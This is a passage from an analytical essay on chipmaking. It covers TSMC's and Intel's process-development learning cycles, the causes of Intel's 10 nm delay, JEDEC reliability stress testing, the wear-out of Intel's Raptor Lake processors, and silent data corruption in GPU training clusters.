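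He could explain the failure only partly, as a difference in how the new film shrank and stressed the layers around it, so it isn't clear whether a larger trial, a longer one or better-chosen tests would have caught it. The failure later saved TSMC time. At 0.13 µm, IBM and its partners chose another spin-on insulator, while Chiang refused to use that type again. IBM's material later had reliability problems, and by his account TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers that combined copper wiring with this newer type of insulator.

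Product variety helps for a similar reason. Every design contains different arrangements of lines and contacts, and some are much more likely to fail than others, as PDF Solutions found when it sorted 20 billion patterns into families. A test chip contains only the arrangements that engineers thought to include, while customers' chips contain many more. TSMC named volume and product variety as the main drivers of defect reduction when it showed its curves in 2025. It also says customers have sent four times as many finished designs for manufacture at 2 nm as they had at 3 nm at the same stage (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*). This is consistent with TSMC's explanation but doesn't prove it, because customers also send more designs to a process that already works well.

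TSMC is expanding 2 nm production unusually fast. It expects the five fabs due to ramp this year to produce 45% more than its first 3 nm process did in its first year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* estimates that this means around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Comptoir du Hardware reports a target of 120,000. TSMC's fabs share recipes and machine settings, so a fix found in one can be applied in all of them. Tom's Hardware suggests that ramping several fabs at once may therefore speed up learning. TSMC says it moved the process from development into its fabs 20% faster than at 3 nm, but doesn't say how long the transfer takes.

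Five fabs could find a rare fault up to five times sooner than one, but each wafer would still take as long to process, and high volume makes a late discovery expensive. By Little's law, a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month with a four-month cycle time has about 80,000 wafers in process. If bad contacts are detected only in the final test, and contacts are made at the 25th of 80 layers, about 55,000 of those wafers already have them. A chipmaker therefore has to reduce defects before raising output, even though it needs the higher output to find the remaining defects.

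### What extra shifts bought

TSMC has tried to speed up development by adding engineering hours. At a dinner, executives from American chipmakers asked Chiang how TSMC could develop a generation in a year to a year and a half when their companies took two. He answered that his engineers worked three shifts and theirs worked one, so his development wafers moved 24 hours a day and theirs moved eight. His wafers would therefore move three times as fast, and he said he would still win even if the executives were twice as clever. He has since called the ratio a little exaggerated, because a night shift is "not very effective".

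The formula from the opening section provides a check on his account. If wafers took a share w of the rivals' cycle and moved three times faster at TSMC, and nothing else differed, TSMC's development time would be w/3 + (1 − w) of theirs. The reported times give a ratio of 0.5 to 0.75, which requires w to be between three-eighths and three-quarters. Semiconductor Engineering's two-thirds is in that range, so his account is at least arithmetically plausible, although TSMC also differed from its rivals in other ways.

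In 2014 TSMC organised a round-the-clock research programme for 10 nm, often called Nightingale in English. Liu (2014), in *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal*, calls it the "Night Hawk Program". More than 400 research staff worked in three shifts and earned 30% more base pay and 50% larger bonuses than their colleagues. TSMC wanted to overtake Intel within two years. Electronic Design's *TSMC pressured as it pursues 16-nm technology*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes hundreds of engineers on a new overnight shift, but links the shift to TSMC's goal of mass-producing 16 nm chips in 2015. The shift may have served both nodes.

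This programme is a better test than Chiang's of what engineers can do when wafer time is fixed, because by then a large chipmaker's machines already ran all night. Extra staff could mainly shorten the time between a result and the next instruction. If a cycle took 50 days in the fab and 30 days of measurement, analysis and decisions, three shifts that did the 30 days' work in 10 would cut the cycle from 80 days to 60, a speed-up of 1.33 times. If the night shifts were weaker and the work took 15 days, the speed-up would be 1.23 times. With ordinary lots that take 120 days in the fab, even cutting the work to 10 days would give a speed-up of only 1.15 times.

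Some of the gain comes from not leaving results overnight. If staff work one eight-hour shift a day, a result that arrives at a random time has a two-thirds chance of arriving when nobody is there, in which case it waits eight hours on average. The average wait over all results is therefore 5.3 hours, and a cycle with 20 such handovers would lose about four and a half days, not counting weekends.

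Hutcheson calculates that if one company gets its analysis in a day and another needs two weeks, the slower one falls a quarter behind after only seven days. This assumes that the analysis is the whole cycle. If each cycle also includes 50 days of wafer time, the fast company takes 51 days per cycle and the slow one 64, so the slow one needs seven cycles, or more than a year, to fall a quarter behind. A quarter's delay is still serious for a company trying to launch a node every two or three years.

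The documented effect of the 2014 programme is small. TSMC had set its 10 nm schedule before the programme began, with trial production in 2015 and volume production in 2016. In June 2014 its chairman, Morris Chang, still gave 2016 for general production, and TSMC's *Technology Leadership* for 2014 still lists trial production in 2015. So the extra shifts did not move the published dates forward. They may have prevented a delay, which would have been a real benefit, given that Intel's 10 nm process ran years late. The dates don't show whether they did, and TSMC had no second team developing the same process without night shifts for comparison.

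The next node, 7 nm, followed at a similar pace. TSMC's *Technology Leadership* for 2015 schedules full development for 2016 and trial production for 2017, two years after the date for 10 nm. The interval then grew to about three years at 3 nm and 2 nm.

AI agents could take over much of the night work in analysis without tiring or needing a pay premium. The calculation above limits how much time that would save, unless the agents also reduce the number of rounds. They would help less with machine breakdowns, the other part of Chiang's explanation. When a machine broke down at two in the morning, TSMC called an engineer, who came in at once, while an American fab would have waited until the next day. That wait would have stopped a development line with only one machine of that type for about seven hours.

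## Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel still led the industry in 2014, when TSMC began its night shifts. Intel's next process, like TSMC's, was labelled 10 nm, but it was much denser and closer to what other companies call 7 nm. Intel first promised 10 nm processors for 2015 but did not ship them in volume until 2019. It had plenty of money and experienced engineers, so the delay helps to separate mistakes that better judgement could have prevented from problems that engineers could find only by processing wafers.

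### Seven years of targets

In September 2012 Mark Bohr, who directed Intel's process architecture group, put 10 nm processors on the company's roadmap for 2015, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). Merritt (2012), in *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*, gave the date as "2015 or later". Bohr told Merritt that some layers would need quadruple patterning but that the process was "still economical".

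Intel's 14 nm process had to come before 10 nm, and it launched late, in late 2014, two and a half years after 22 nm instead of the usual two. The Wall Street Journal's *Intel explains rare stumble keeping pace with Moore's Law* (2015) describes a yield chart, apparently for 14 nm, that Intel's head of manufacturing, William Holt, showed to analysts. Yield started much lower than on the previous process and fell for several months before engineers began to control the defects.

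In July 2015 Intel postponed volume production of 10 nm chips by nearly a year, according to the hardware site AnandTech, and added another family of 14 nm processors to fill the gap. CRN's *Moore's Law Delay* reported that Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, blamed harder lithography and the growing number of patterning steps.

In early 2018, Intel announced that it was shipping 10 nm processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Has Banner Quarter, Announces 10nm Systems Available In 2019, Stock Tumbles* (2018), these were low-end dual-core chips, sold only in China, with the built-in graphics switched off. Chipmakers often switch off parts that don't work, so yield was probably poor even on a simple chip. That April, Intel (2018) postponed volume production to 2019.

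| Date of announcement | Expected volume production or launch |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | 2015 |
| before July 2015 | late 2016 |
| July 2015 | second half of 2017 |
| before April 2018 | second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

Intel met its last target date, reporting in July 2019 that it was shipping Ice Lake, its first 10 nm processor family made in volume (Intel, 2019). In July 2015 it had expected to need another two to two and a half years, but it took four. A year after Ice Lake, Intel had still not launched its first 10 nm server processor, and it expected its first 10 nm desktop processor in the second half of 2021.

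The July 2020 release that gave those dates also announced a separate delay (Intel, 2020). Yield on the next process, 7 nm, was about twelve months behind Intel's internal target, and products would come about six months later than planned. Bob Swan, who had replaced Krzanich, blamed a "defect mode" that lowered yield (The Next Platform). He expected the first 7 nm processor in late 2022 or early 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Intel later renamed the process Intel 4, and it reached laptops in December 2023.

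### Four new features in one process

In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich said the company wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area at 10 nm as at 14 nm. It had aimed for 2.4 times in the step to 14 nm, and he said the usual increase at other companies was 1.5 to 2 times. To reach 2.7, Intel combined four features that it had never used in production.

The first was quadruple patterning, which multiplies coarse printed lines by repeated deposition and etching. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* explains how this works for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The fab prints sacrificial lines 136 nm apart, coats their sides with a film and removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin strips, spaced 68 nm apart. The fab etches the strips' pattern into a second sacrificial layer and repeats the procedure, which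 leaves fins 34 nm apart.

An error in the width of the first lines carries through to the fins. If the lines come out 2 nm too wide, the strips are alternately 70 and 66 nm apart, and the spacing from one fin to the next runs 34, 36, 34 and 32 nm instead of 34 nm throughout. The method also makes only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further masks to cut them to length, and a cut in the wrong place can damage the neighbouring line. Krzanich said that some features took four, five or six layers of patterning. According to McLellan's *Intel 10nm* (2018), Intel used quadruple patterning for the fins and the two lowest wiring layers, where slides by Mistry (2017) show the closest wires 36 nm apart.

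Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in those two wiring layers. Copper atoms spread into the surrounding insulator, so a copper wire needs a protective lining, which does not get thinner as the wire gets narrower. In a trench 18 nm wide, a 3 nm lining on each side would leave only 12 nm for the copper. In very narrow wires, the current also pushes copper atoms along until a gap opens. Cobalt atoms move less, and cobalt wires need less lining. Intel reported half the resistance and five to ten times better protection against gaps forming in this way. It also replaced tungsten with cobalt in the contacts to the transistors. But to use cobalt, the fab had to fill very narrow slots with an unfamiliar metal without leaving voids, and then polish the surface flat.

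The third change moved the gate contact, which connects to the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. This contact normally sits beside the transistor, where it is unlikely to touch anything by accident. Intel placed it directly above the transistor, which made each standard cell (a small ready-made circuit that designers use to assemble chips) about 10% smaller. The gate contact is then very close to the contacts that carry current in and out of the transistor. To keep them apart, the fab caps the gate with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide. One etch opens the nitride without attacking the carbide, and a second does the reverse. WikiChip Fuse counts only three extra steps, but Dick James, an analyst who reviewed Intel's December 2017 conference paper on the process, noted that they depend on each etch sparing the other material.

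The fourth change was to the dummy gates at the edges of each cell, which do no switching and only separate it from its neighbours. Adjacent cells had two dummy gates between them at 14 nm but share the space of one at 10 nm, which saves about 20% of the area. The fab builds a temporary gate in that space, removes it and keeps etching until it has cut through the fin. An etch that stops too early can let current leak from one cell to the next, and one that spreads sideways can damage the transistors on either side.

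Together, the new contact position and the single dummy gate would shrink a cell to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its former area, which raises density about 1.4 times. The other changes account for a further factor of about 1.9, so without the first two, Intel's step would have been within the industry's usual range.

### How one repair could cause another fault

Intel has not published a breakdown of its defects, but the structure of the process shows how the faults could interact. For example, the fab etches down the top of each cobalt contact beside the gate and fills the space with a silicon carbide cap, so any error in how deep it etches the cobalt becomes an error in the thickness of the cap.

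Suppose the carbide cap should be 10 nm thick, and the etch that opens the gate contact removes nitride five times as fast as carbide. Etching a 30 nm hole through the nitride then also removes 6 nm of the cap. If some gate contacts fail to open, the obvious fix is to etch for 50% longer, but that removes 9 nm of the cap and leaves 1 nm. Any contact whose cobalt is 1 nm too high then has no protection and shorts to the gate. To fix the short, the engineers have to go back to the cobalt step.

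One fault can also hide another. An open contact cuts off the transistor below it, so engineers can't use the electrical test to tell whether that transistor leaks until they have repaired the contact and run another lot.

Yield also improves slowly when a process has several problems. If each of the four features independently ruined half the chips, about 6% would work. Perfecting one feature would raise yield to 12.5%, which is still too low to sell most products at a profit. Short loops on single features also miss the interactions between features, and four features make six pairs.

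### Testing the explanations

Intel attributed its 14 nm delay to slow experiments. De Maesschalck (2015), in *Intel confident it can shrink to 7nm in 2018 without EUV*, reports Bohr's view that a process with more masks takes longer to return results from the fab, which slows yield improvement. Burt (2015), in *Intel Eyes 10nm Chips as 14nm Hits Market*, quotes Bohr as saying, "We may have underestimated the learning rate."

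Intel tried to avoid delays at 10 nm by moving test wafers through the line faster. *Intel at ISSCC 2015* (Cutress, 2015) reported in February 2015 that Intel's 10 nm pilot lines were running 50% faster than the 14 nm lines had. This was not enough to keep the process on schedule, and five months later Intel postponed it by nearly a year.

A rough calculation also suggests that long cycles were a secondary cause. ASML estimated that EUV would save at least a month of cycle time at 7 nm, a similar process. If repeated patterning added a month to each of 15 learning cycles, the total would be 15 months. Development wafers usually travel as hot lots, which would reduce this to about six months, compared with a slip of nearly four years from 2015 to 2019. However, long cycles make every other problem worse because each extra round of repairs takes longer.

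Intel's executives later put more weight on the number of changes. Krzanich said, "We think we bit off a little too much in this case." Murthy Renduchintala, who ran engineering, said in Intel's *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that the difficulty was delivering "all the revolutionary modules" that the density goal required. Both men had a reason to blame ambition, which sounds better than poor execution, but their account fits the structure of the process and what happened at TSMC.

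TSMC had the same lithography available in the same years, and its first 7 nm process also did without EUV. TSMC was starting high-volume production of 7 nm in April 2018, as Intel was postponing 10 nm again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. TSMC's design was also ambitious. James gives 0.027 square micrometres for its announced 7 nm memory cell, compared with 0.0312 for Intel's smallest. The lack of EUV therefore can't explain Intel's delay by itself.

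TSMC divided the work differently. It went from 16 nm to 7 nm through its own 10 nm process, while Intel went from 14 nm to the equivalent of 7 nm in one step. Two steps of 1.64 times each multiply to 2.7 times, and each is within the range Krzanich called normal. TSMC's engineers could also learn from production wafers between steps. TSMC kept copper in its wiring and did not put contacts over the active gate until 5 nm.

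Intel's own 7 nm process fits this explanation less well. Intel lowered its density goal to a 2.4-fold increase and adopted EUV, yet by 2020 yield was a year behind plan. EUV was new to Intel's production lines, so 7 nm was not a conservative process either. Still, the second delay suggests that Intel had problems beyond one overambitious set of features.

The evidence about cobalt is mostly second-hand. Charlie Demerjian of the website SemiAccurate claimed in 2018 that the metal was causing trouble at 10 nm. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) lists it with the lack of EUV as a reason for Intel's fall, and says that Applied Materials had warned Intel that its cobalt machines were not ready. It doesn't identify a source for the warning. Krzanich explained the delay to investors in 2018 as a patterning problem. Intel returned to copper, clad with cobalt, for the lowest wires of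 Intel 4. It may have done so because it had struggled with cobalt, or only because it wanted lower resistance.

There is better evidence that Intel's managers accepted optimistic schedules. In February 2015, after the trouble at 14 nm, Intel still expected 10 nm in 2016 and thought 7 nm was feasible in 2018. That July, just after postponing 10 nm, it still hoped for 7 nm in 2019. In April 2018 Krzanich described the 10 nm chips that Intel was shipping as "the densest, highest performing products out there", although the only known ones were the low-end processors in China.

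An optimistic schedule can stop a company from preparing alternatives in case physical defects, such as voids in wires, delay a process. Intel had tied its new processor designs to 10 nm, so delays to the process also delayed the designs. In 2018 the company was still selling processors based on a 2015 design.

Intel may also have had no fallback for its cobalt wiring. When asked at the December 2017 conference about cobalt's resistance, Intel's speaker answered, "I've not run copper at these line widths for a long time." If he meant this literally, Intel had no recent copper process to return to, though he may only have been avoiding the question.

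A shortage of test wafers is harder to establish. Swan, then chief financial officer, said in April 2018 that Intel had bought 10 nm equipment it was not yet using, and Krzanich said that about 80% of its equipment could move from one node to the next. Machines were therefore probably not the constraint by then. Intel spent $3.3 billion on research and development in the first quarter of both 2017 and 2018, so the company did not respond to the delay by spending much more. But that figure covers chip design as well as manufacturing, and it does not show how many development wafers Intel ran between 2013 and 2016, when they would have mattered most.

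The delay most likely happened because Intel made too many interdependent changes at once, long cycles slowed each repair, and optimistic planning left the company without a good alternative. Cobalt probably contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

### What Intel changed, and the 18A record

In 2018 Renduchintala said that Intel had designed 7 nm to balance density against performance and a predictable schedule. Krzanich also wanted to build processors from several smaller pieces of silicon, each made on whichever node suited it. A late node then delays only the pieces that need it. Pressman (2020) reported in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement* that Swan went further after the 7 nm delay and said Intel might use another company's fabs.

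Intel's 18A process, its competitor to TSMC's 2 nm, again combines two large changes, nanosheet transistors and power wiring on the back of the wafer. This time Intel first tested the power wiring on wafers with an older, proven transistor, so that engineers could tell which change caused a fault. Patel and Koch also expected 18A to be about as dense as 3 nm processes, despite its name, so Intel was no longer trying to lead on density at the same time.

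They wrote in October 2024 that Intel was already ramping up 18A, and cited a report that its defect density was on track. Intel had just cancelled 20A, the process planned before 18A, and they thought its reasons were financial rather than technical.

Less public information is available from 2026. Nenni posted an article on an industry forum, *Intel delays 18A schedule*, claiming that yield problems had delayed part of 18A's mass production. Intel had not confirmed this and said it was on track. Forum members did not recall any announced delay to the process, and one blamed the late server processors on packaging, the step that joins separate chips into one product. Intel was using a new method to bond chips directly to each other. Diamond Rapids, a server processor planned for 18A, may be delayed into 2027.

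By then Intel had launched Panther Lake, a family of laptop processors built on 18A. This is much better than the token 10 nm chip of 2018 and suggests that the reforms helped. But laptop chips are an easy test of yield because they are small. One forum member put the 18A part of another laptop processor at around 80 mm². By the Poisson formula, a chip of that size would yield about 67% even at 0.5 defects per cm², about five times the density that TSMC reported for its 5 nm process several months into production. Large server chips made in volume or defect figures that outsiders can check would be stronger evidence.

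### What better judgement could have avoided

By the end of 2014, Intel could have rejected the 2015 date from its own experience. Its previous step, a 2.4-fold increase in transistor density, had taken two and a half years, so a 2.7-fold increase with less familiar materials was unlikely to be faster. TSMC did not start volume production at a comparable density until about April 2018. Probably no company could have met Intel's original date, so much of the delay was a forecasting error. Intel started shipping Ice Lake about 15 months after TSMC started 7 nm, and this gap roughly measures the time that better choices might have saved.

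Intel could have made some of those choices on paper, using existing data. It could have left out the new contact position and the single dummy gate, accepted a roughly 1.9-fold increase in density, and added the two features in a later version. It could have kept a copper process running alongside the cobalt one. An engineer, or a capable AI system, could also have worked out from the drawings that the cobalt's depth would determine the protective cap's thickness, and planned early wafers to test the two together.

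Engineers could learn other facts only by processing wafers, such as how often cobalt leaves a void when a fab fills a billion slots, how much an etch varies from the centre of a wafer to its edge, and how far the first lines of a quadruple pattern drift over a month of production. They could have measured these sooner with earlier and larger trials, but they could not have calculated them reliably for materials that nobody had used in this way.

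In April 2018 Krzanich said that Intel understood its yield problems and had defined the improvements, which would "take time to implement and qualify". Ice Lake did not ship until about 15 months later. If Intel's process had about 85 mask layers, a hot lot would have taken about 35 days, and a learning cycle, including a month of analysis, would have taken about 65. Seven such cycles would fit in 15 months. If the diagnosis was complete, Intel spent most of that time proving the repairs and raising output. If it was incomplete, the repairs must have exposed further faults, as they would in the cobalt example.

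The 7 nm delay followed a similar course. Swan said in July 2020 that Intel had already found the root cause and saw "no fundamental roadblocks". The first processors reached buyers almost three and a half years later, although Intel spent some of that time designing the product.

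## Proving that chips last: stress tests and Intel's Raptor Lake failures

A process can reach good yield and still make chips that wear out too soon. Intel had this problem with its Raptor Lake desktop processors, which it made on Intel 7, a later version of its 10 nm process. Chipmakers try to prevent such failures with stress tests during reliability qualification. Because engineers can't wait years for results, they speed up wear with heat, voltage and moisture.

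### Compressing nine years into six weeks

JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, publishes the usual list of tests. For the main one, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009) requires chipmakers to run 231 chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C or hotter and at or above their maximum rated voltage. The chips come from three production lots, 77 from each, and none may fail. The current edition (2022) may differ in detail.

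Heat speeds up wear because many failures start with atoms or electric charges moving out of place, and they need energy to move. The Arrhenius equation estimates how much faster this happens at the stress temperature than in normal use:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), the barrier that the atoms or charges must overcome. Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. JEDEC's example uses 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C (398 K) and normal use at 55 °C (328 K). E/k is then about 8,120, the difference in brackets is 0.000536, and the acceleration is exp(4.35), or about 78. So 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or about nine years.

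A test with no failures also sets an upper limit on the rate of random failures. If chips fail at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in N hours is e^(−λN). Here N is 231 × 78,000, or about 18 million hours. At 51 failures per billion hours, λN is 0.92 and the chance of seeing no failures is 40%. At any higher rate, that chance is lower. Seeing no failures therefore shows, with 60% confidence, that the rate is below 51 per billion hours. At 90% confidence the limit is about 128.

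These results depend on the chip's operating temperature, and chips that train AI models run at full load for months. If a chip runs at 85 °C, the test's acceleration factor falls to about 10, and 1,000 hours of testing represent only 1.1 years of use. Proving a five-year life would then take about 4,500 hours, or six months. JEDEC warns that its standard test may cover less time than a particular use requires.

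### Moisture, temperature swings and wear on the wafer

Other chips go through other tests at the same time. One test looks for early failures, which usually come from hidden manufacturing flaws. It takes only 48 to 168 hours, but a chipmaker must test 9,163 chips without a failure to show with 60% confidence that no more than 100 in a million fail early.

Chipmakers can test for corrosion by keeping chips at 85% humidity, either at 85 °C for 1,000 hours or at 130 °C for 96 hours. According to JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, the shorter test is equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C for parts that finish absorbing moisture within 24 hours. Other parts may need longer because the water has to soak in before it can do damage.

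Temperature swings crack solder joints, because silicon, metal and plastic expand by different amounts. In one version of JEDEC's test, chips go through 700 swings between −55 °C and 125 °C. JEDEC assumes the damage from each swing rises with the square of the temperature change, so these 180 °C swings do as much damage as 14,175 swings of 40 °C (700 × (180/40)²). It expects a server to go through 44 swings of 40 °C in 11 years.

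AI chips could use up this margin much faster. Suppose a training job pauses every ten minutes to save its work, and the chips cool by 20 °C each time. By the same rule, the test covers 56,700 of these smaller swings, and the job would reach that number in about 13 months.

Chipmakers study three slower kinds of wear earlier, using small test structures on the wafer. These structures don't need a complete chip, so the work can start well before the process flow is finished. JEDEC requires this data for a new process or a relevant new material, but not for each new product.

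One kind of wear is breakdown of the thin insulator under a transistor's gate. Voltage slowly creates defects in the insulator until they form a path for current. Engineers apply much higher voltages than normal, measure how long the insulator lasts, and extrapolate to estimate its life at normal voltage. If each extra 0.1 V shortens that life tenfold, an insulator that lasts 8.8 hours at 1.15 V should last 10,000 times as long, or ten years, at 0.75 V. But if the true factor is eight, it will last only about four years. Engineers can reduce this error by testing at voltages closer to normal, but those tests take longer.

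Chips also wear out through electromigration, the current-driven movement of metal atoms that Intel tried to reduce with cobalt wiring. The usual model combines the Arrhenius equation with a term for current. Lifetime often falls with the square of the current, so tripling the current shortens a wire's life to a ninth. Engineers can also heat the test wires to around 300 °C, because a bare wafer has no solder or plastic to melt.

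The third is transistor drift. Charges become trapped in and around the gate insulator, so the transistor needs more voltage to switch on. A common approximation is that this voltage shift grows with the sixth root of time. A shift of 10 millivolts after 1,000 hours would reach 21 millivolts after ten years under the same conditions. Engineers can therefore measure the early part of the curve and predict the rest. Better models, including AI models, could shorten this kind of test the most, because the wear is measurable from the start, whereas insulator breakdown gives much less warning.

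### Why hotter tests stop working

By the Arrhenius equation, a test at 200 °C needs only about 40 hours to stand for nine years. But this applies only to failures with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. Heat speeds up failures with a lower barrier much less, so a hotter, shorter test covers less of their life:

| Test temperature | Test time that stands for nine years at 0.7 eV | Use covered by the same test at 0.3 eV |
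|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,000 hours | 9 months |
| 150 °C | 300 hours | 4.5 months |
| 200 °C | 40 hours | 6 weeks |

Too much heat also causes failures that would never happen in use. JEDEC warns that it can create voids where two metals diffuse into each other at different speeds. Common solders melt at a little over 200 °C. Heat above 180 °C can also hide a real problem by suppressing stress migration, in which mechanical stress slowly opens gaps in the wires. JEDEC recommends against using its standard conditions when engineers suspect that the test itself is causing the failures.

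Testing more chips at once can shorten a test for random failures, but not a test for ageing. Running 2,310 chips for 100 hours gives the same 18 million hours of equivalent use as running 231 chips for 1,000 hours, and so the same limit on random failures. But each chip ages by the equivalent of only 11 months, so the test would miss a fault that starts in the fifth year.

A failed test also delays the process by much more than six weeks. Suppose a fault appears at the end of the test, engineers need two weeks to explain it, a hot lot with the repair takes 50 days, and packaging takes another two weeks. The second 1,000-hour test then finishes 120 days after the first. Better diagnosis can shorten only the two weeks spent explaining the fault. JEDEC requires new tests after major changes to the process, such as a new metal or a different lithography wavelength, so a late improvement can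 mean repeating tests.

### How Raptor Lake processors wore out

Intel sold Raptor Lake chips as its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, starting in late 2022. Some became unstable and crashed in ordinary use. Intel called the problem "Vmin shift", after the minimum voltage at which a processor works correctly. This voltage rises as a chip ages, and once it exceeds the voltage the chip receives, the chip starts making errors.

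In *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford of Intel traced the fault to a clock tree circuit, which distributes the timing signal inside each processor core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit unusually quickly, which changed the signal's duty cycle, the share of each clock tick for which the signal is on. At 6 GHz, a tick lasts 167 picoseconds and each half lasts 83. If ageing shortened one half by 10 picoseconds, circuits that work during that half would lose 12% of their time.

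Intel identified four conditions that could cause the damage:

- Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended.
- The processor's built-in control software, called microcode, let the top models run in their faster modes even when they were hot.
- The microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long.
- The microcode and the motherboard's software raised the voltage when the processor was idle or lightly loaded.

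Intel released microcode updates in June, August and September 2024, each for a different condition. It added a fourth later, after reports about computers that had run for days with little activity. Engineers could write and distribute each update quickly, but by June 2024 the oldest processors had been in use for about 20 months. Puget Systems, a computer builder, describes the September update as a way to prevent further degradation, so it can't restore processors that have already worn.

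Intel has not explained why its tests missed the problem. One likely reason is that the processors ran at higher voltages in use than in testing. JEDEC's test uses the maximum voltage on the chip's data sheet, so it represents years of use only if the chip stays within that limit. Intel confirmed from returned processors that a microcode algorithm had requested incorrect, elevated voltages. If an extra 0.1 V shortened life tenfold, as in the insulator example, a chip that should last nine years would last about 11 months.

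Idle time may also matter. When a clock signal stops, some transistors in the clock tree stay under stress while others rest, so the transistors age unevenly, which can shift the duty cycle. A test that keeps the chip busy would cause less uneven aging. Intel has not said whether idle time caused this kind of aging in Raptor Lake.

A longer test at the wrong voltage would probably have missed the fault too. But engineers could have taken a few early processors, measured within days the voltages that the microcode requested at idle, and repeated the stress test under those conditions. A better engineer or AI system could have caught this part of the problem earlier, unlike the slow ageing itself.

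### Silent errors in AI data centres

One owner commented below Hannaford's post that Intel's diagnostic tool had passed a processor with two faulty cores. When the owner tested the cores one at a time, one gave a wrong answer within 11 seconds. Nobody appears to have verified this, but data centre operators have found similar faults in AI chips.

Engineers call these faults silent data corruption, because the chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older, random bit flips. Computer Architecture Today attributes the faults to defects that factory tests missed, ageing, and small timing differences between chips.

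ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published two studies of silent errors in its training clusters. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is about 370 faulty GPUs per billion hours, seven times the 51 per billion hours that JEDEC's test can rule out. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would develop a new silent fault almost every day. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the GPUs probably ran hotter than 55 °C, but JEDEC's test would also miss many of these faults. Lei's team repeated one calculation 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and estimated that it went wrong about twice in a billion operations. Other inputs to the same calculation produced no errors.

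The other study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 faulty GPUs. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The errors usually became more frequent over time, and the GPU's maker suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the resistance of its circuits. This pattern looks like ageing, though the sample is small.

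The studies disagree about how well standard diagnostic tests work. Zheng and colleagues found that these tests miss more than 60% of faulty GPUs, while Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70%. The tests and the sets of GPUs probably differed. Even at 70% detection, the tests would miss about 100 of the roughly 325 faulty GPUs that a 100,000-GPU cluster would develop each year.

Most interruptions have other causes. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues attribute about 1.4% of the hardware failures in Meta's run to silent GPU errors, which would be about six. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many failures needed repair by the supplier. By comparison,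 even at 51 failures per billion hours of chip operation, only about 0.04% of chips would fail each year.

### What a company could skip for its own data centres

A company that makes chips only for its own data centres has no outside customers to satisfy, and it controls the voltage, cooling and software. JEDEC's standard already gives it some freedom, because JEDEC prefers tests designed for known operating conditions to its default list and lets chipmakers use a third of the usual sample for a single expensive product. With 77 chips instead of 231, testing can establish only that random failures are below about 150 per billion hours, rather than below 51.

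**Cooler chips and lower voltage.** Running the chips at 65 °C instead of 85 °C would make them last almost four times as long, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and 1,000 hours of testing would then stand for 4.3 years of use. Lowering the voltage slows the wear further but also slows the chip. If speed falls in proportion to voltage, a 10% cut makes the chip 10% slower but reduces its power use by about 27%. If electricity is scarce, the company could run 37% more chips on the same power and do 23% more work. If wafers are scarce, it can't add chips and does 10% less work. The voltage also can't go too low, because a chip running close to its minimum voltage starts making errors after only a little ageing.

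**A shorter service life.** For chips that run at 65 °C, a test needs only about 470 hours (20 days) to represent two years of use, which is more than three weeks shorter than the standard test. At 85 °C, the same two years take about 1,800 hours, so a company that wants a short test also has to keep its chips cool. To keep 100,000 chips running, it would need to buy 50,000 a year instead of the 25,000 it would need with a four-year life. The extra cost would be small if it planned to replace its chips with a better generation after two years anyway. But two years is still long enough for the silent errors that ByteDance saw after about a year.

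**Spare chips.** Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. The servers were available 99.5% of the time, so each was down about seven minutes a day on average. The team projected from this that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures, which would cost more than $1 million a month in their example. Raising availability to 99.9% would cut the extra capacity needed by three quarters. A company could accept less reliable chips and buy more spares, but making the spares would use wafers, and spares only help once someone knows which chip has failed.

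Finding a silent fault takes extra computing. Lei and colleagues' checks, which look for suspicious results during training and confirm them when the GPU would otherwise be idle, slowed training by 0.86%. In *TrainSDC* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues tested a method that repeats the most sensitive calculations on the same GPU and compares the results. It slowed training by 1.65–6.76% and could miss a GPU that makes the same mistake both times. They tested it only on small models with artificial, temporary errors, while all the faults that Lei's team found were permanent. The developers of the Laguna models stress-test every server before a run and compare data fingerprints during training. According to their *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), one defective machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because those runs used smaller numbers.

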